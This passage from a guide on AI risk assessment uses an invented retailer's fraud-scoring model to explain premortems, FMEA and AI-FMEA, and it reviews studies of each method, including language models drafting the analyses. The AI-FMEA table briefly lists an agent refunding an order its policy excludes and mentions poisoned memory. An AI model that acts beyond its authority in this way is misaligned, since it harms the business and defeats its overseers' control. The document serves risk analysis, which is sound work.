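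The group discusses safeguards only after this. EFCOG has the whole team suggest them for each risk in turn. McDermott has people spend two minutes writing what they personally could do, which makes it harder to assign all the work to somebody who isn't there. Weak suggestions such as "monitor closely" are common, and the leader should ask who will monitor what.

To set priorities quickly, EFCOG gives each person perhaps three sticky notes to place on the risks that worry them most. The votes show how many people are worried about a failure, not how bad it would be. A danger that only one person understands may get only one vote, so any reason that could lead to a level 4 or 5 loss on the retailer's severity scale should go forward whatever the vote.

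Finally, the risks go into the risk register. Klein has the project manager review the list after the meeting, which gives the person with the most invested in the plan a chance to drop awkward entries. Someone independent, such as the head of risk, should keep a copy. EFCOG treats the premortem's results as the register's first draft. Staff sort the risks by project activity, then review every activity for further risks.

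Some users avoid writing anything down. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, used the exercise on American defence strategies, and Miller's team learned something new in each of a couple of dozen reviews of military concepts. But they ran it quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. They feared that internal opponents would quote the list of reasons for failure as proof of a bad plan, that the list would leak, and that participants would weaken the plan by trying to remove every risk. Companies have similar fears and may also worry about lawsuits. However, a risk has to be recorded before anyone can be made its owner. The retailer could record the reasons without the names of the people who gave them, which would protect its employees but not the company.

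### A session on the scoring model

Suppose the retailer holds a premortem a month before it launches version 1, the narrow model that scores refund requests for fraud. The people and figures are invented. Seven people take part: the operations director, the data scientist who trained the model, a payments engineer, a fraud reviewer, a warehouse supervisor, a customer service agent and, as the wild card, the manager of one of the retailer's shops. The head of risk runs the meeting and, after the briefing, makes this statement:

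"It is next March. We switched the scoring model off this morning. It has done serious harm to the company or its customers, and the board wants each of you to explain how."

They write for ten minutes. The data scientist's first reason is "bad data", and the head of risk asks which data. By the end they have 19 different reasons, including these four:

- The fraud reviewer says that when the queue gets too long in January, the shift manager will raise the cut-off so that fewer requests need a review.
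- The warehouse supervisor says that at Christmas staff scan whole pallets as "received" without opening the parcels. An empty box then counts as an honest return in the customer's history.
- The payments engineer says that if the scoring service goes down, the payment software may read a missing score as zero and pay the claim.
- The customer service agent says that students in a hall of residence all have the same address, which could look like one fraudster with many accounts. Hurried reviewers might report them to the fraud database that lenders use.

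The data scientist knew about none of this, and a test of the model's accuracy would not have revealed the first three.

Each member of the group has three votes, for a total of 21. The January cut-off gets seven, the unopened parcels six, the missing scores four and the shared address one. The other three votes go to reasons further down the list. That afternoon the engineer checks the missing scores and finds that the software already sends unscored requests to a reviewer, so the team closes that item and records why. The cut-off, the parcels and the shared address go into the register.

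| Failure mode | Credible path to harm | Severity | Owner | Safeguard to consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives high scores to honest customers who share an address | Reviewers report 120 students in one hall for fraud | 4, for rights | Head of customer service | Staff need evidence besides the score before they report anyone |
| The model gives low scores to accounts whose returns nobody has inspected | A fraud ring builds up clean records, then claims for 150 laptops a month at $900 each. The quarterly stock count reveals a loss of $405,000 | 3, for money | Warehouse manager | Staff open every return worth over $200 before scanning it |
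| The system pays suspicious requests without a review | The shift manager raises the cut-off, and 400 false claims averaging $150 get through, for a loss of $60,000 | 2, for money | Operations director | A second person approves any change, which expires after a day |

Ranking by severity reverses the order of the votes. Six of the seven people had never dealt with a hall of residence, but all seven remembered last January's queue.

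The register has no figure for likelihood yet. The premortem has produced explanations, and an explanation that convinces everyone in the room can still be very unlikely. For the unopened parcels, the team could begin by opening 200 parcels from last week's pallets and counting the empty ones.

### What nobody in the room can imagine

A premortem works best when somebody already knows about each problem, as in this session. It helps less when nobody on the team can picture the harm. Boyarskaya and colleagues call this a "failure of imagination," a phrase from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke. They examined 35 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that in 2020 asked researchers to describe how their work could cause harm.

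Many of the researchers described mass disasters or harm to a company, but overlooked harm to individuals and minority groups. Others placed the responsibility on whoever might misuse the work, or wrote about its benefits instead. Some were sure that a failure would have no ethical or social consequences. The sample was small. People who want to publish a paper also have a reason not to dwell on its dangers, so some may have imagined more harms than they wrote down.

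Silence and inaction may be the bigger problem in large accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were well known beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. A premortem could have listed such hazards, but whether anyone acted on the list would have depended on who had the authority to stop the project.

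Outside material can help when people run out of ideas. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools for this, including Farsight, which takes the instructions a developer is writing for an AI application and finds reports of similar past incidents. *AHA! Facilitating AI Impact Assessment by Generating Examples of Harms* describes software that gives paid online workers and a language model short scenarios of AI misbehaviour and prompts them to identify who might suffer. The researchers examined 4,113 of the resulting harms from five uses of AI. The workers and the model together produced more diverse examples than either did alone, and nine professionals in responsible AI found harms in the examples that they believed they would have missed. Diverse examples help somewhat in finding severe failures, but a list of thousands takes a lot of sorting.

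The refund team would do best to write its own reasons before looking at incidents and machine-generated suggestions. Otherwise people may spend the silent period rewording what they have just read.

### What the experiments measured

Klein writes in his article that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". The figure comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. *The premortem*, a short review of the research, explains that people in the study who treated an event as certain gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who treated it as possible. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their results don't support the word "correctly". If the refund team thinks of 13 causes instead of ten, the extra three could all be trivial.

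The error also appears in *A Human-Centered Approach to Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), which recommends premortems to developers. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* changes it to a claim of a 30% gain in accuracy.

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. In 2010 Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked 178 university students to assess a plan for dealing with an H1N1 flu outbreak. Each student did a premortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, wrote a general critique, or was in a control group. According to *The premortem*, imagining failure reduced confidence about twice as much as listing cons, with or without pros. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

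In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students judge a university's plan for handling a security breach, which gave them five days to change their email passwords. Some did a premortem, imagining that the plan had failed, some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell further in the premortem group than in the others, and the effect was large by the usual standards (*d* = 0.81, *p* = 0.024). In a second experiment with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem in groups and those who did it alone, but with so few people the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

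Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with, and neither group of researchers carried out the plans to see whether they would work. The rise in confidence after the students thought of solutions is also a little worrying, because a safeguard that has only been written down protects nobody. The refund team should not feel reassured until someone has built and tested the safeguard.

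A related technique is also in doubt. An earlier study reported that students became less overconfident about an exam after listing reasons they might do badly, but *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (Munnich, Ortega and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study and did not get the same result. The students listed possible reasons without assuming that they had already failed, so this does not directly refute the premortem.

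*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest premortem experiments, four studies in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems lowered their confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failing put more of the blame on things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely than the others to take action to improve their results.

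These people were thinking about their own performance, and a team discussing a shared plan may behave differently. Even so, the refund team could easily fill its list with outside causes, such as clever criminals and unreliable vendors. MITRE's question about what we did that caused us to fail is a simple way to counter this. The game developers studied by Roose and colleagues had a related problem acting on the reasons they found. Their teams found an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons were that the game was too complex, yet few teams simplified their games.

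### Tests of what people find

The 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff is important for worst-case analysis because they could compare the teams' answers with something that had really happened. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, which used either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Every team received the same plan, which was to take a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact and add a fuse that detonates near a target. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks and suggest changes.

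A panel of senior academics then scored each risk for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced it. A risk needed more than 70 on both scales to count as a "quality" risk. The scenario came from a real project in which the planners had missed some serious problems, and the panel checked which teams had found them. The premortem teams produced more quality risks and better changes to the plan, and were better at finding the problems the real planners had missed.

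This is the best evidence that a premortem can reveal rare and damaging failures, but it comes from one scenario and about 20 teams. The team is the appropriate unit of analysis because its members influence one another. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, the thesis from the same research, reports that the premortem was superior in "three of the hypothesis tests", which suggests that it was not superior on every measure.

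Andrew Dickinson describes a similar result from auditing, a field closer to refunds. In a 2009 experiment with 111 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, those who used a premortem identified more and better fraud risks than those who brainstormed.

Outperforming brainstorming is a fairly weak test of the premortem, though, because a company interested in disasters could simply ask its staff to describe the worst case. Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared these two methods in work completed in 2017. In one experiment, 72 people used one method or the other to evaluate their group's plan for an engineering task, and the number of reasons or solutions did not differ significantly between the methods. In another, 82 people worked alone or in groups on a complex plan that was new to them, and the premortem produced more reasons. Groups also thought of more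 solutions than individuals did.

One possible explanation is that the premortem helps more when the plan is unfamiliar, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including the setting and the task. Counting reasons is also the wrong measure for a safety team, because one reason for a death matters more than twelve reasons for a late delivery. The comparison did not establish which method found the most severe failures.

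In both experiments, however, the reasons fell into different categories depending on the method. The two questions seem to make people look at a plan differently, so it makes sense for the retailer to ask both. The head of risk could run the premortem first and then spend ten minutes asking for the worst credible outcome of each reason on the list. In the scoring session, that extra question might raise the group's estimate of the harm to the 120 students from a few awkward phone calls to refused loans.

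The same research also tested performance by having small teams of army cadets tackle six short field challenges. The teams used a quick premortem for half of the challenges and their normal method of checking plans for the other half. *Premortem light* (2016), an early account, reports 48 cadets, but the final total was 52. With the premortem, the teams made fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer overall. This is better evidence than a change in confidence because the cadets carried out their plans. But the test measured frequent, minor errors, and a method could reduce those without revealing a catastrophe that happens once in ten years.

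### Thirty-nine sessions at Savannah River

The most extensive field data come from Savannah River, where staff analysed 39 premortems held over almost eight years. The sessions lasted about three hours on average and yielded between 11 and 60 risks each, for a total of 1,232. Of the 425 risks that reached project registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems. Staff found the other 112 in later reviews by going through each project activity with guide lists and ordinary brainstorming.

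EFCOG concludes that the premortem finds risks "far more efficiently than other techniques". The data cannot support this because there was no control group of similar projects that started with another method. The premortem also had the advantage of coming first, so it got the credit for every obvious risk, and the later reviews could add only what was left. If the reviews had come first, they might have found most of the 425 risks.

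Staff graded the risks for 19 projects. Of the risks that came from premortems, 40% were low, 41% moderate and 13% high. The other 6% were what EFCOG calls force majeure, which it counts as major. Because 81% of the risks were not major, a total of 60 risks in half a day mainly measures how quickly people can list ordinary problems. It is still fine for a premortem to find moderate risks, and most projects have more of them than major ones.

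The more important result is that the premortems may have missed about a quarter of the major risks that the site eventually identified. If EFCOG's charts are right and apply to all 425 risks, the premortems found about 59 major risks and the later reviews found about 21 more. The charts may be wrong, because the one for the later reviews shows exactly the same four percentages as the one for the premortems. The two groups may have matched to the nearest percentage point, or someone may have printed the same chart twice.

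The true share could be higher, since the data would not include risks that both methods missed. EFCOG also does not report which risks later became real problems. It suggests that the later reviews found new risks because the teams knew more about their projects by then and because the guide lists directed their attention to specific topics.

### Premortems on AI projects

Nobody appears to have published a study that tests premortems on AI projects, either against another method or against the failures that later occurred. Recommendations are easier to find, such as the proposal in *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) to use premortems to foresee worst-case scenarios. More broadly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) noted that structured ways of analysing future risks, common in fields such as nuclear safety, were not yet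 widely used for AI.

Dorton, Ministero and colleagues (2023) make the fullest argument for using premortems in *Foresight for ethical AI*. They listed four causes of the harm done by predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Then they looked for similar risks in earlier premortems on other subjects. They found matches for three: police officers who were poor at entering data, officials who manipulated crime figures, and a lack of guidance on how to use the forecasts.

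The researchers who did the matching already knew what had gone wrong, which a police force holding a premortem before launch would not. The unmatched cause is also the one most specific to AI. Biased records made the software send police back to the same neighbourhoods, which seemed to confirm its forecasts. Dorton and colleagues thought that wargames, in which experienced people play out how a system will be used, would reveal this feedback loop. The three matched causes all concern the people around the software, and it is reasonable to expect a premortem to be better at finding causes of that kind.

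Other studies are related but do not settle the question. In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, Bettin, Steelman and colleagues held a premortem on a new system that combined software with people and physical parts. Dorton and colleagues report that the premortem revealed risks in how users might behave. In the workshops described in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), people imagined working for a company with a companion chatbot or a system for allocating kidneys, and listed benefits, risks and remedies without first assuming failure. *Adaptive Planning* (2024) compares students' premortem answers with those of a language model, so the AI took part in the exercise but was not its subject.

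A useful trial would be fairly easy to design. A company with 20 AI projects could run a premortem on half of them and ask a worst-case question about the other half. An outside panel could then grade the predicted failures by severity without knowing which method produced them, and two years later the company could compare the predictions with the incidents that occurred. Severe incidents might be too rare to count, but near misses would provide some data.

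### How much the list leaves out

Until someone runs that trial, the retailer can estimate how much its own sessions miss. It needs two groups that work separately on the same plan. Suppose the first finds 12 failures that could reach level 4 or 5, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second group has found half of the first group's failures. If it found half of all the failures there are, its 10 imply a total of about 20:

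12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the groups have listed 16 failures, so about four remain unlisted. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The method assumes that the groups search independently and that every failure is equally easy to find. But colleagues overlook many of the same failures, and the strangest ones are the hardest to think of, so the number missing is probably higher than four. The estimate is very rough with lists this short, but a small overlap between them is a clear sign that most failures have yet to be found.

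On present evidence, a premortem is an easy way to learn what people know but haven't said, and it may find rare failures better than brainstorming does. It can still miss the worst failure, so if the refund team finds nothing at level 5, it should not conclude that no such failure exists. EFCOG is enthusiastic about premortems but insists that one must not be a project's only risk assessment. The seven people in the scoring session talked about parcels, queues and students, but none of them mentioned the program that converts refunds into foreign currencies. Nobody in the room worked on it, and it had never caused trouble. A method such as FMEA, which goes through the system part by part, would require someone to ask how that program could fail.

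## Listing failure modes part by part

A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can only be as complete as its list of parts, so the team draws up that list before discussing what could go wrong.

### Drawing the boundary

The team first decides where the system begins and ends. For version 1, the scoring model, a sensible boundary runs from the arrival of a request to the moment the customer has the money or a final refusal. Drawing the boundary around the model alone would mean less work, but it would leave out the delivery records the model reads, the staff who act on its scores and the software that sends the money. Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2024), in *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, argue for the wider boundary in hospitals. They point out that bad outcomes in radiation treatment often come from the workflow rather than a technical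 fault.

The team divides the system inside the boundary into data, model, interfaces, human steps and the surrounding process, and writes down what each part is supposed to do. "Gives false claims higher scores than honest ones" is a better description than the vague "helps prevent fraud", because anyone with a set of old claims can test whether it is still true. For each function, the team asks what would happen if the part did nothing, or did its job wrongly, late or in the wrong cases, and treats each credible answer as a failure mode.

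The team then records the cause, the effects on customers and the company, and the existing controls. A safeguard proposed at the premortem, such as opening every return worth over $200, doesn't count as a control until warehouse staff are doing it. Mercolli and colleagues leave existing controls out of the first round to avoid biasing the ratings. The retailer has to include them because its severity scale depends on how long a failure lasts before somebody notices.

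The row ends with three ratings. For severity, the team uses the five levels that the retailer's leaders have already agreed. It needs similar scales for occurrence and detection:

| Rating | Occurrence: chance that the failure starts in a given year | Detection: share of cases that get past existing controls before doing harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1 in 1,000 | Under 1% |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to under 1 in 100 | 1% to under 10% |
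| 3 | 1 in 100 to under 1 in 10 | 10% to under 50% |
| 4 | 1 in 10 to under 9 in 10 | 50% to under 90% |
| 5 | 9 in 10 or more | 90% or more |

### Five rows for the scoring model

A full worksheet for version 1 might have 60 rows. These five show one failure in each kind of part, and their figures are invented. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detection.

| Part and function | Failure mode | Cause | Effects | Existing controls | S | O | D |
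|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data: the delivery company's feed shows whether a customer has sent the goods back | Parcels collected from customers' homes appear as "not sent" | The delivery company renames a status code | The model gives these customers high scores, and reviewers refuse about 500 valid claims a month | Reviewers check the delivery record, which comes from the same feed | 4 | 4 | 5 |
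| Model: gives false claims higher scores than honest ones | Claims for laptops returned as empty boxes get low scores | The training data contained few frauds of this kind | The retailer pays 400 false claims a month and loses $1.08 million in a quarter | Staff count the stock once a quarter | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Interface: passes each score to the payment software | Scores arrive on a scale of 0 to 1, not 0 to 100 | A model update changes the format | Every score falls below the cut-off, and the retailer pays $5,000 in false claims before a manager notices the empty review queue | Staff test ten sample requests before each update | 1 | 4 | 2 |
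| Human step: reviewers decide the claims above the cut-off | Reviewers refuse claims because of the score alone | The queue is long and the score looks authoritative | Up to 120 honest customers a month lose a $40 refund, or $57,600 in a year | A manager rereads one refusal in five before it goes out | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Surrounding process: a program converts refunds into foreign currencies | Refunds in yen go out as the same number of dollars | A software update drops the currency code | Each month, 600 customers who are owed ¥6,000 (about $40) receive $6,000, and the retailer loses $3.6 million | Finance staff check the bank statement at the end of the month | 5 | 3 | 5 |

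The currency program gets the highest severity rating in the worksheet, although none of the seven people at the premortem mentioned it.

The first row is the hardest to rate. Customers book a home collection when they can't easily carry a parcel to a shop, and in this example most of them are disabled. Nobody intended to treat them differently, so one team member might give the failure a 2, the level for customers who don't get refunds they are owed. The team settles on 4, the level for treating customers worse because of a disability, and writes down why. The model's overall accuracy would hardly change, since 500 errors are 0.5% of the month's requests. The reviewers would not catch the mistake either, because they see the same wrong record as the model. The team found this common-cause failure by asking where the reviewers get their information.

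### Rating a failure that has never happened

The retailer hasn't launched version 1 yet, so most of these failures have no history, but the team can often count past occurrences of an event earlier in the chain. Suppose the delivery company has renamed its status codes twice in the past four years. At that rate, the chance of another change in the next year is about 40%, which puts the home-collection failure at 4 unless someone can show that most changes are harmless.

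A clean record is weaker evidence than people expect. A fault with a 39% chance of occurring each year has about a 5% chance of not occurring in six years. So if the currency program has run for six years without this fault, that record alone can't support a rating below 4, though the team may want to give it a 1. The team gives it a provisional rating of 3 because the engineer who maintains the program tests it with yen after most updates.

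Where staff check the same thing twice, their records can provide both ratings. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, did this at an American cancer clinic, where physicists check each treatment plan before treatment and again in the first week. Out of 2,358 plans, the first check caught eight dose calculation errors and the second caught two more. If both checks are equally good, each catches this share of the errors that reach it:

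1 − 2 ÷ 8 = 75%

The number of errors that occurred, including those nobody caught, is then:

8² ÷ (8 − 2) ≈ 11

The error occurred in about 0.5% of plans, and about 6% of errors got past both checks. A national panel of experts had estimated 0.15% and 2%. Kim and colleagues concluded that the panel's occurrence figure didn't fit their clinic, but they had too few errors to reject its detection figure. The retailer could have a second reviewer repeat a month's work and do the same calculation. This would not help with the home collections, because both reviewers would rely on the same wrong record and catch nothing.

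When there is nothing to count, Mercolli and colleagues recommend assuming that the model is unreliable until its vendor provides evidence. On ten-point scales, they give an AI system of unknown robustness an 8 for severity and a 10 for detection, but only a 3 for occurrence because they don't expect anyone to deliberately attack a hospital's scan reader. The retailer can't reuse that 3, since fraudsters will try to fool its model every day. Reusing ratings is risky in general. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* warns against analysing the ratings it collected from published studies, which used different scales and definitions.

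### Why AI is harder to divide into parts

An engineer who analyses a pump can list the seal, the motor and the valve, and knows how each wears out. A scoring model can't be split into parts this way, because it calculates every score from a large set of numbers acting together, and none of them breaks. Mercolli and colleagues therefore treat the AI system as one step in the workflow and list just three causes of a wrong prediction: failed hardware, an unstable model and unsuitable input. This is practical, but it gives little detail about the model, which is the part that worries people most. The retailer would learn more by grouping the model's errors by the circumstances in which they occur, with separate rows for laptops, shared addresses and gifts returned in January.

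Those circumstances also determine the occurrence rating. A model that is wrong 1% of the time overall may be wrong almost every time for customers who use home collection in the week after a code changes. A model can also misread an input that looks ordinary, such as an image that someone has altered in ways a human would hardly notice.

A wrong output can also look like a right one. A broken sensor may show zero or stop responding, but a false claim scored 12 looks like any honest claim scored 12. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes 15 ways that applications built on language models can fail, many of them without an error signal. A model may invent a fact in fluent prose, lose an early instruction when a conversation gets too long, or produce a well-formed answer that breaks a business rule. The cause may also be several steps upstream of where the trouble appears. Vinay's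 list draws on earlier research and doesn't show how common each failure is, but the team can use it to prompt ideas for version 2, the drafting assistant. The team would be prudent to give failures that produce no error signal a 5 for detection until somebody can name the control that would catch them.

A system can fail even when every part seems to have worked. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) imagine a maintenance assistant that retrieves an old version of a procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The repair is wrong, even though the search worked, the text was clear and the technician did as instructed. A team that examined each part separately could miss this, which is why *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, from Australia's science agency CSIRO, lists complex system-level failures as a weakness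 of the method.

### AI-FMEA

Pan and colleagues propose a version of the method called AI-FMEA. The team assigns each failure to one or more of four levels, so that it looks beyond the model:

| Level | What goes wrong | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1: technical component | The model, its data or the software around it | The feed misreports home collections |
| 2: operational loop | The order of steps, or the rules for checking and stopping | The refund agent retries a payment that has already gone through |
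| 3: agentic conduct | An action that the agent had no authority to take | The agent refunds an order that the policy excludes |
| 4: network and governance | The links between agents, or the oversight of the whole system | Nobody has to approve changes to the feed |

One incident can belong to several levels. The home-collection failure starts at level 1 but lasts for months because of the gap at level 4. If the worksheet had only the level 1 entry, the retailer would fix the code and leave the gap.

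Pan and colleagues list 12 general failure modes, including drift, overconfidence, unsafe actions and poisoned memory. For each, they give typical causes, engineering controls and detection signals, which are observable signs that the failure has begun. The signals are the most useful addition for the retailer because staff can watch for them, whereas a detection rating of 5 only means that a failure is hard to see. For home collections, the signal could be a sudden rise in the share of parcels marked "not sent", which a member of staff could check for every morning. The published table has no numerical ratings, so the retailer would have to combine it with its own scales.

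They also change what counts as a failure. They count it as a failure when a generative model reaches a correct answer through invalid reasoning, and as a success when it recognises that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. Under this rule, a drafting assistant that invents a refund policy has failed even if it gives the customer the right refund date. This is sensible because the next policy it invents may be wrong.

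A conventional FMEA can stay valid until the design changes. Pan and colleagues want staff to retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes, because the old evidence may no longer apply. The retailer should therefore record the model's version on the worksheet and reopen the relevant rows after each update.

Nobody has yet shown that AI-FMEA finds more failures than ordinary FMEA. The paper's three case studies use self-driving cars, an image classifier and a simulation of errors in machine perception to illustrate statistical methods, but they don't test the AI-FMEA worksheet.

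### Whether two teams would write the same worksheet

Two competent teams can fill in very different FMEA worksheets, even though the method looks more objective than a premortem. For *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two hospital teams in the same English health trust analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012) reports in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* that each team listed about 50 failure modes, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams' five highest-priority failures also differed, and one team's total score was almost four times the other's.

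The overlap formula that the retailer used for its premortems gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed:

50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147

Together they listed 83 failures, so about 64 would remain. The true number could be lower, since two teams may describe the same failure at different levels of detail. It could also be higher if both teams tended to miss the same failures, as they did at least once. In their 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues compared the worksheets with three years of incident reports. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of the 22 relevant incidents. Seven of the other nine involved doses that patients never received, which was the most common kind of incident in the reports and which neither team had listed. It is easy to overlook a step that doesn't happen, so the retailer's team should begin each part by asking what would happen if that part did nothing.

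The teams' ratings didn't match the reports either. The teams gave most failures a severity of 5 to 7 out of 10, while the staff who reported similar incidents recorded minor harm or none. The teams also expected most of the failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff expected them about once a year. These differences are less damaging to the ratings than they seem, because staff don't report every incident and the teams were rating the harm an error could cause rather than the harm it caused in a particular case.

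Agreement also depends on who does the rating. Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time gated proton therapy*, asked three physicists and three radiation therapists to rate failures in a new cancer treatment, and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. The physicists agreed closely on severity at every stage, with values from 0.83 to 0.95. On detection, their agreement was 0.95 for the stage in which staff assess whether the treatment suits a patient, but it fell to 0.39 when the therapists' ratings were included. With only six raters, the exact values mean little. But physicists and therapists may well know different things about which checks work in practice, as the retailer's data scientist and fraud reviewer probably do.

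The way a team combines its ratings also affects which failures get priority. Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had one team rate 30 failures in chemotherapy both by averaging individual scores and by discussion. Almost three-fifths of the failures got different scores under the two methods, and discussion put nearly twice as many above the cut-off for priority. Averaging hides disagreement, and discussion can favour whoever argues best. The physicists in *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* used a good compromise, in which each physicist rated the failures alone, the group discussed those with a wide spread of scores, and each person then revised their score or kept it. The retailer could do the same whenever two people's ratings differ by two or more levels. If they still disagree after the discussion, both ratings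 should stay on the worksheet.

In *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*, Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber (2012) reviewed the evidence and advised against using FMEA to rank failures numerically, though they thought mapping a process with people from several professions was valuable. Westgard quotes their estimate that each analysis takes 96 hours of staff time, with eight people attending eight 90-minute meetings. Many organisations can't spare that much time. According to *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in children's and adolescents' hospital care proposed 19 analyses during a six-month trial, completed eight and dropped seven for lack of time.

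### Letting a language model write the draft

Filling in the worksheet takes so much work that engineers have begun asking language models to do it. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, gave models architecture diagrams of car systems, had them produce complete FMEA forms, and compared the forms with answers that an expert had validated. The models were 92% accurate in extracting signals and classifying components, and 70–90% accurate in rating severity, occurrence and detection. Poor or complicated diagrams reduced accuracy, and the models couldn't reliably devise new ways to detect a failure, so a person had to review the forms. The rating accuracy figures are hard to interpret because, as the hospital studies show, another expert might have given different ratings.

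A larger test, reported in *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gave worse results. It used 3,000 real cases from car makers' safety analyses, all concerning a vehicle that accelerates when it shouldn't. Nine models described the hazard and rated the risk. Most were very good at naming the people in danger, but the best scored only 0.2 out of 1 for matching the experts' account of how the danger arose. The best score for assigning the final safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels the same weight as common ones.

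The most dangerous kind of error was to class a hazardous case as needing no special safety measures. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the share of hazardous cases misclassified this way from 14.9% to 41.0%. Wu and colleagues advise experts to concentrate on details of the situation that the models left out and on whether a driver could have regained control, which the models judged badly.

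Language models seem more useful for suggesting failures than for rating them. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tried four models on an AI tool for planning radiation treatment that experts had already analysed twice. The models proposed 190 failure modes. Reviewers removed 67 duplicates and 44 that were meaningless or irrelevant, which left 79 new ones. The three that the reviewers considered most serious all concerned responsibility, such as staff skipping a check because they assumed the software had done it.

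The reviewers also had to correct the ratings. The models gave an average severity of 7.3 out of 10, compared with the experts' 4.1, and rated failures as much harder to detect. That error is safer than the one in the car study, but it would still make a few severe failures hard to pick out among dozens of exaggerated ones. The study had no third group of experts working without AI, so experts might have found some of the 79 in another ordinary meeting.

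An AI's draft list can also affect which hazards its reviewers think of. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that people who start from an AI's list spend most of their effort checking it (60–70%, by the paper's estimate) and doubt any hazard it omits. The paper is theoretical, but it cites an earlier study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed, so such lists may need a lot of checking. Siddique suggests that analysts write their own list first and then ask the AI what is missing, or that people and AI work separately and then combine their lists.

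The drafting tool can also fail. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) analysed their own tool, which uses language models to carry out system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback. The hazards they found include a report released with unresolved errors, results that nobody can trace to a particular model version, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the analysis. From these they derived eight rules for running such tools, including logging every model call and blocking the release of any report that fails its checks.

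They then gave the tool a description of itself and looked for the eight rules in its output. A strong pair of models produced all eight, and a weaker pair produced three. The choice of model also affected ordinary analyses of a braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. With identical instructions, models from five companies listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. The longer lists are not necessarily better. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that no safety engineers have judged the lists yet, and the scores come from a program that searches the text for keywords.

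The refund team could reasonably fill in its own worksheet first, ask two different models what is missing, and check each suggestion with the person who runs that part of the system. It should also check that the diagram is complete before giving it to the models, because they are unlikely to find the currency program if nobody drew it.

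## Tracing how a severe failure would unfold

Once the worksheet is complete, the refund team can work out how the failures in its few most severe rows would develop. The worksheet is not much help with this, because each row follows one failure while everything else works normally, and disasters usually combine several failures. The *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), written for NASA, warns that a combination of common, nearly harmless events is often more dangerous than a single rare one.

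In the home-collection failure, for example, a renamed status code leads reviewers to refuse valid claims. An engineer could fix the code in an hour. The failure does serious harm only if nobody notices it for a long time, and that depends on other people and programs.

Suppose the retailer has added some safeguards since the team filled in the worksheet. An input check scans each day's delivery file for oddities and emails a data engineer if it finds any. A monitoring program emails the same engineer when the share of refused claims jumps. Customers can also appeal to a separate team. The refund team wants to know how these safeguards could all fail together.

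### Working backwards with a fault tree

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with one loss, called the top event, and works backwards to its causes. The method originated in American aerospace and missile programmes in the early 1960s. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation of roughly this kind at NASA put the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back so low that the agency became reluctant to make such calculations. It relied on FMEA and similar methods instead until the *Challenger* accident in 1986.

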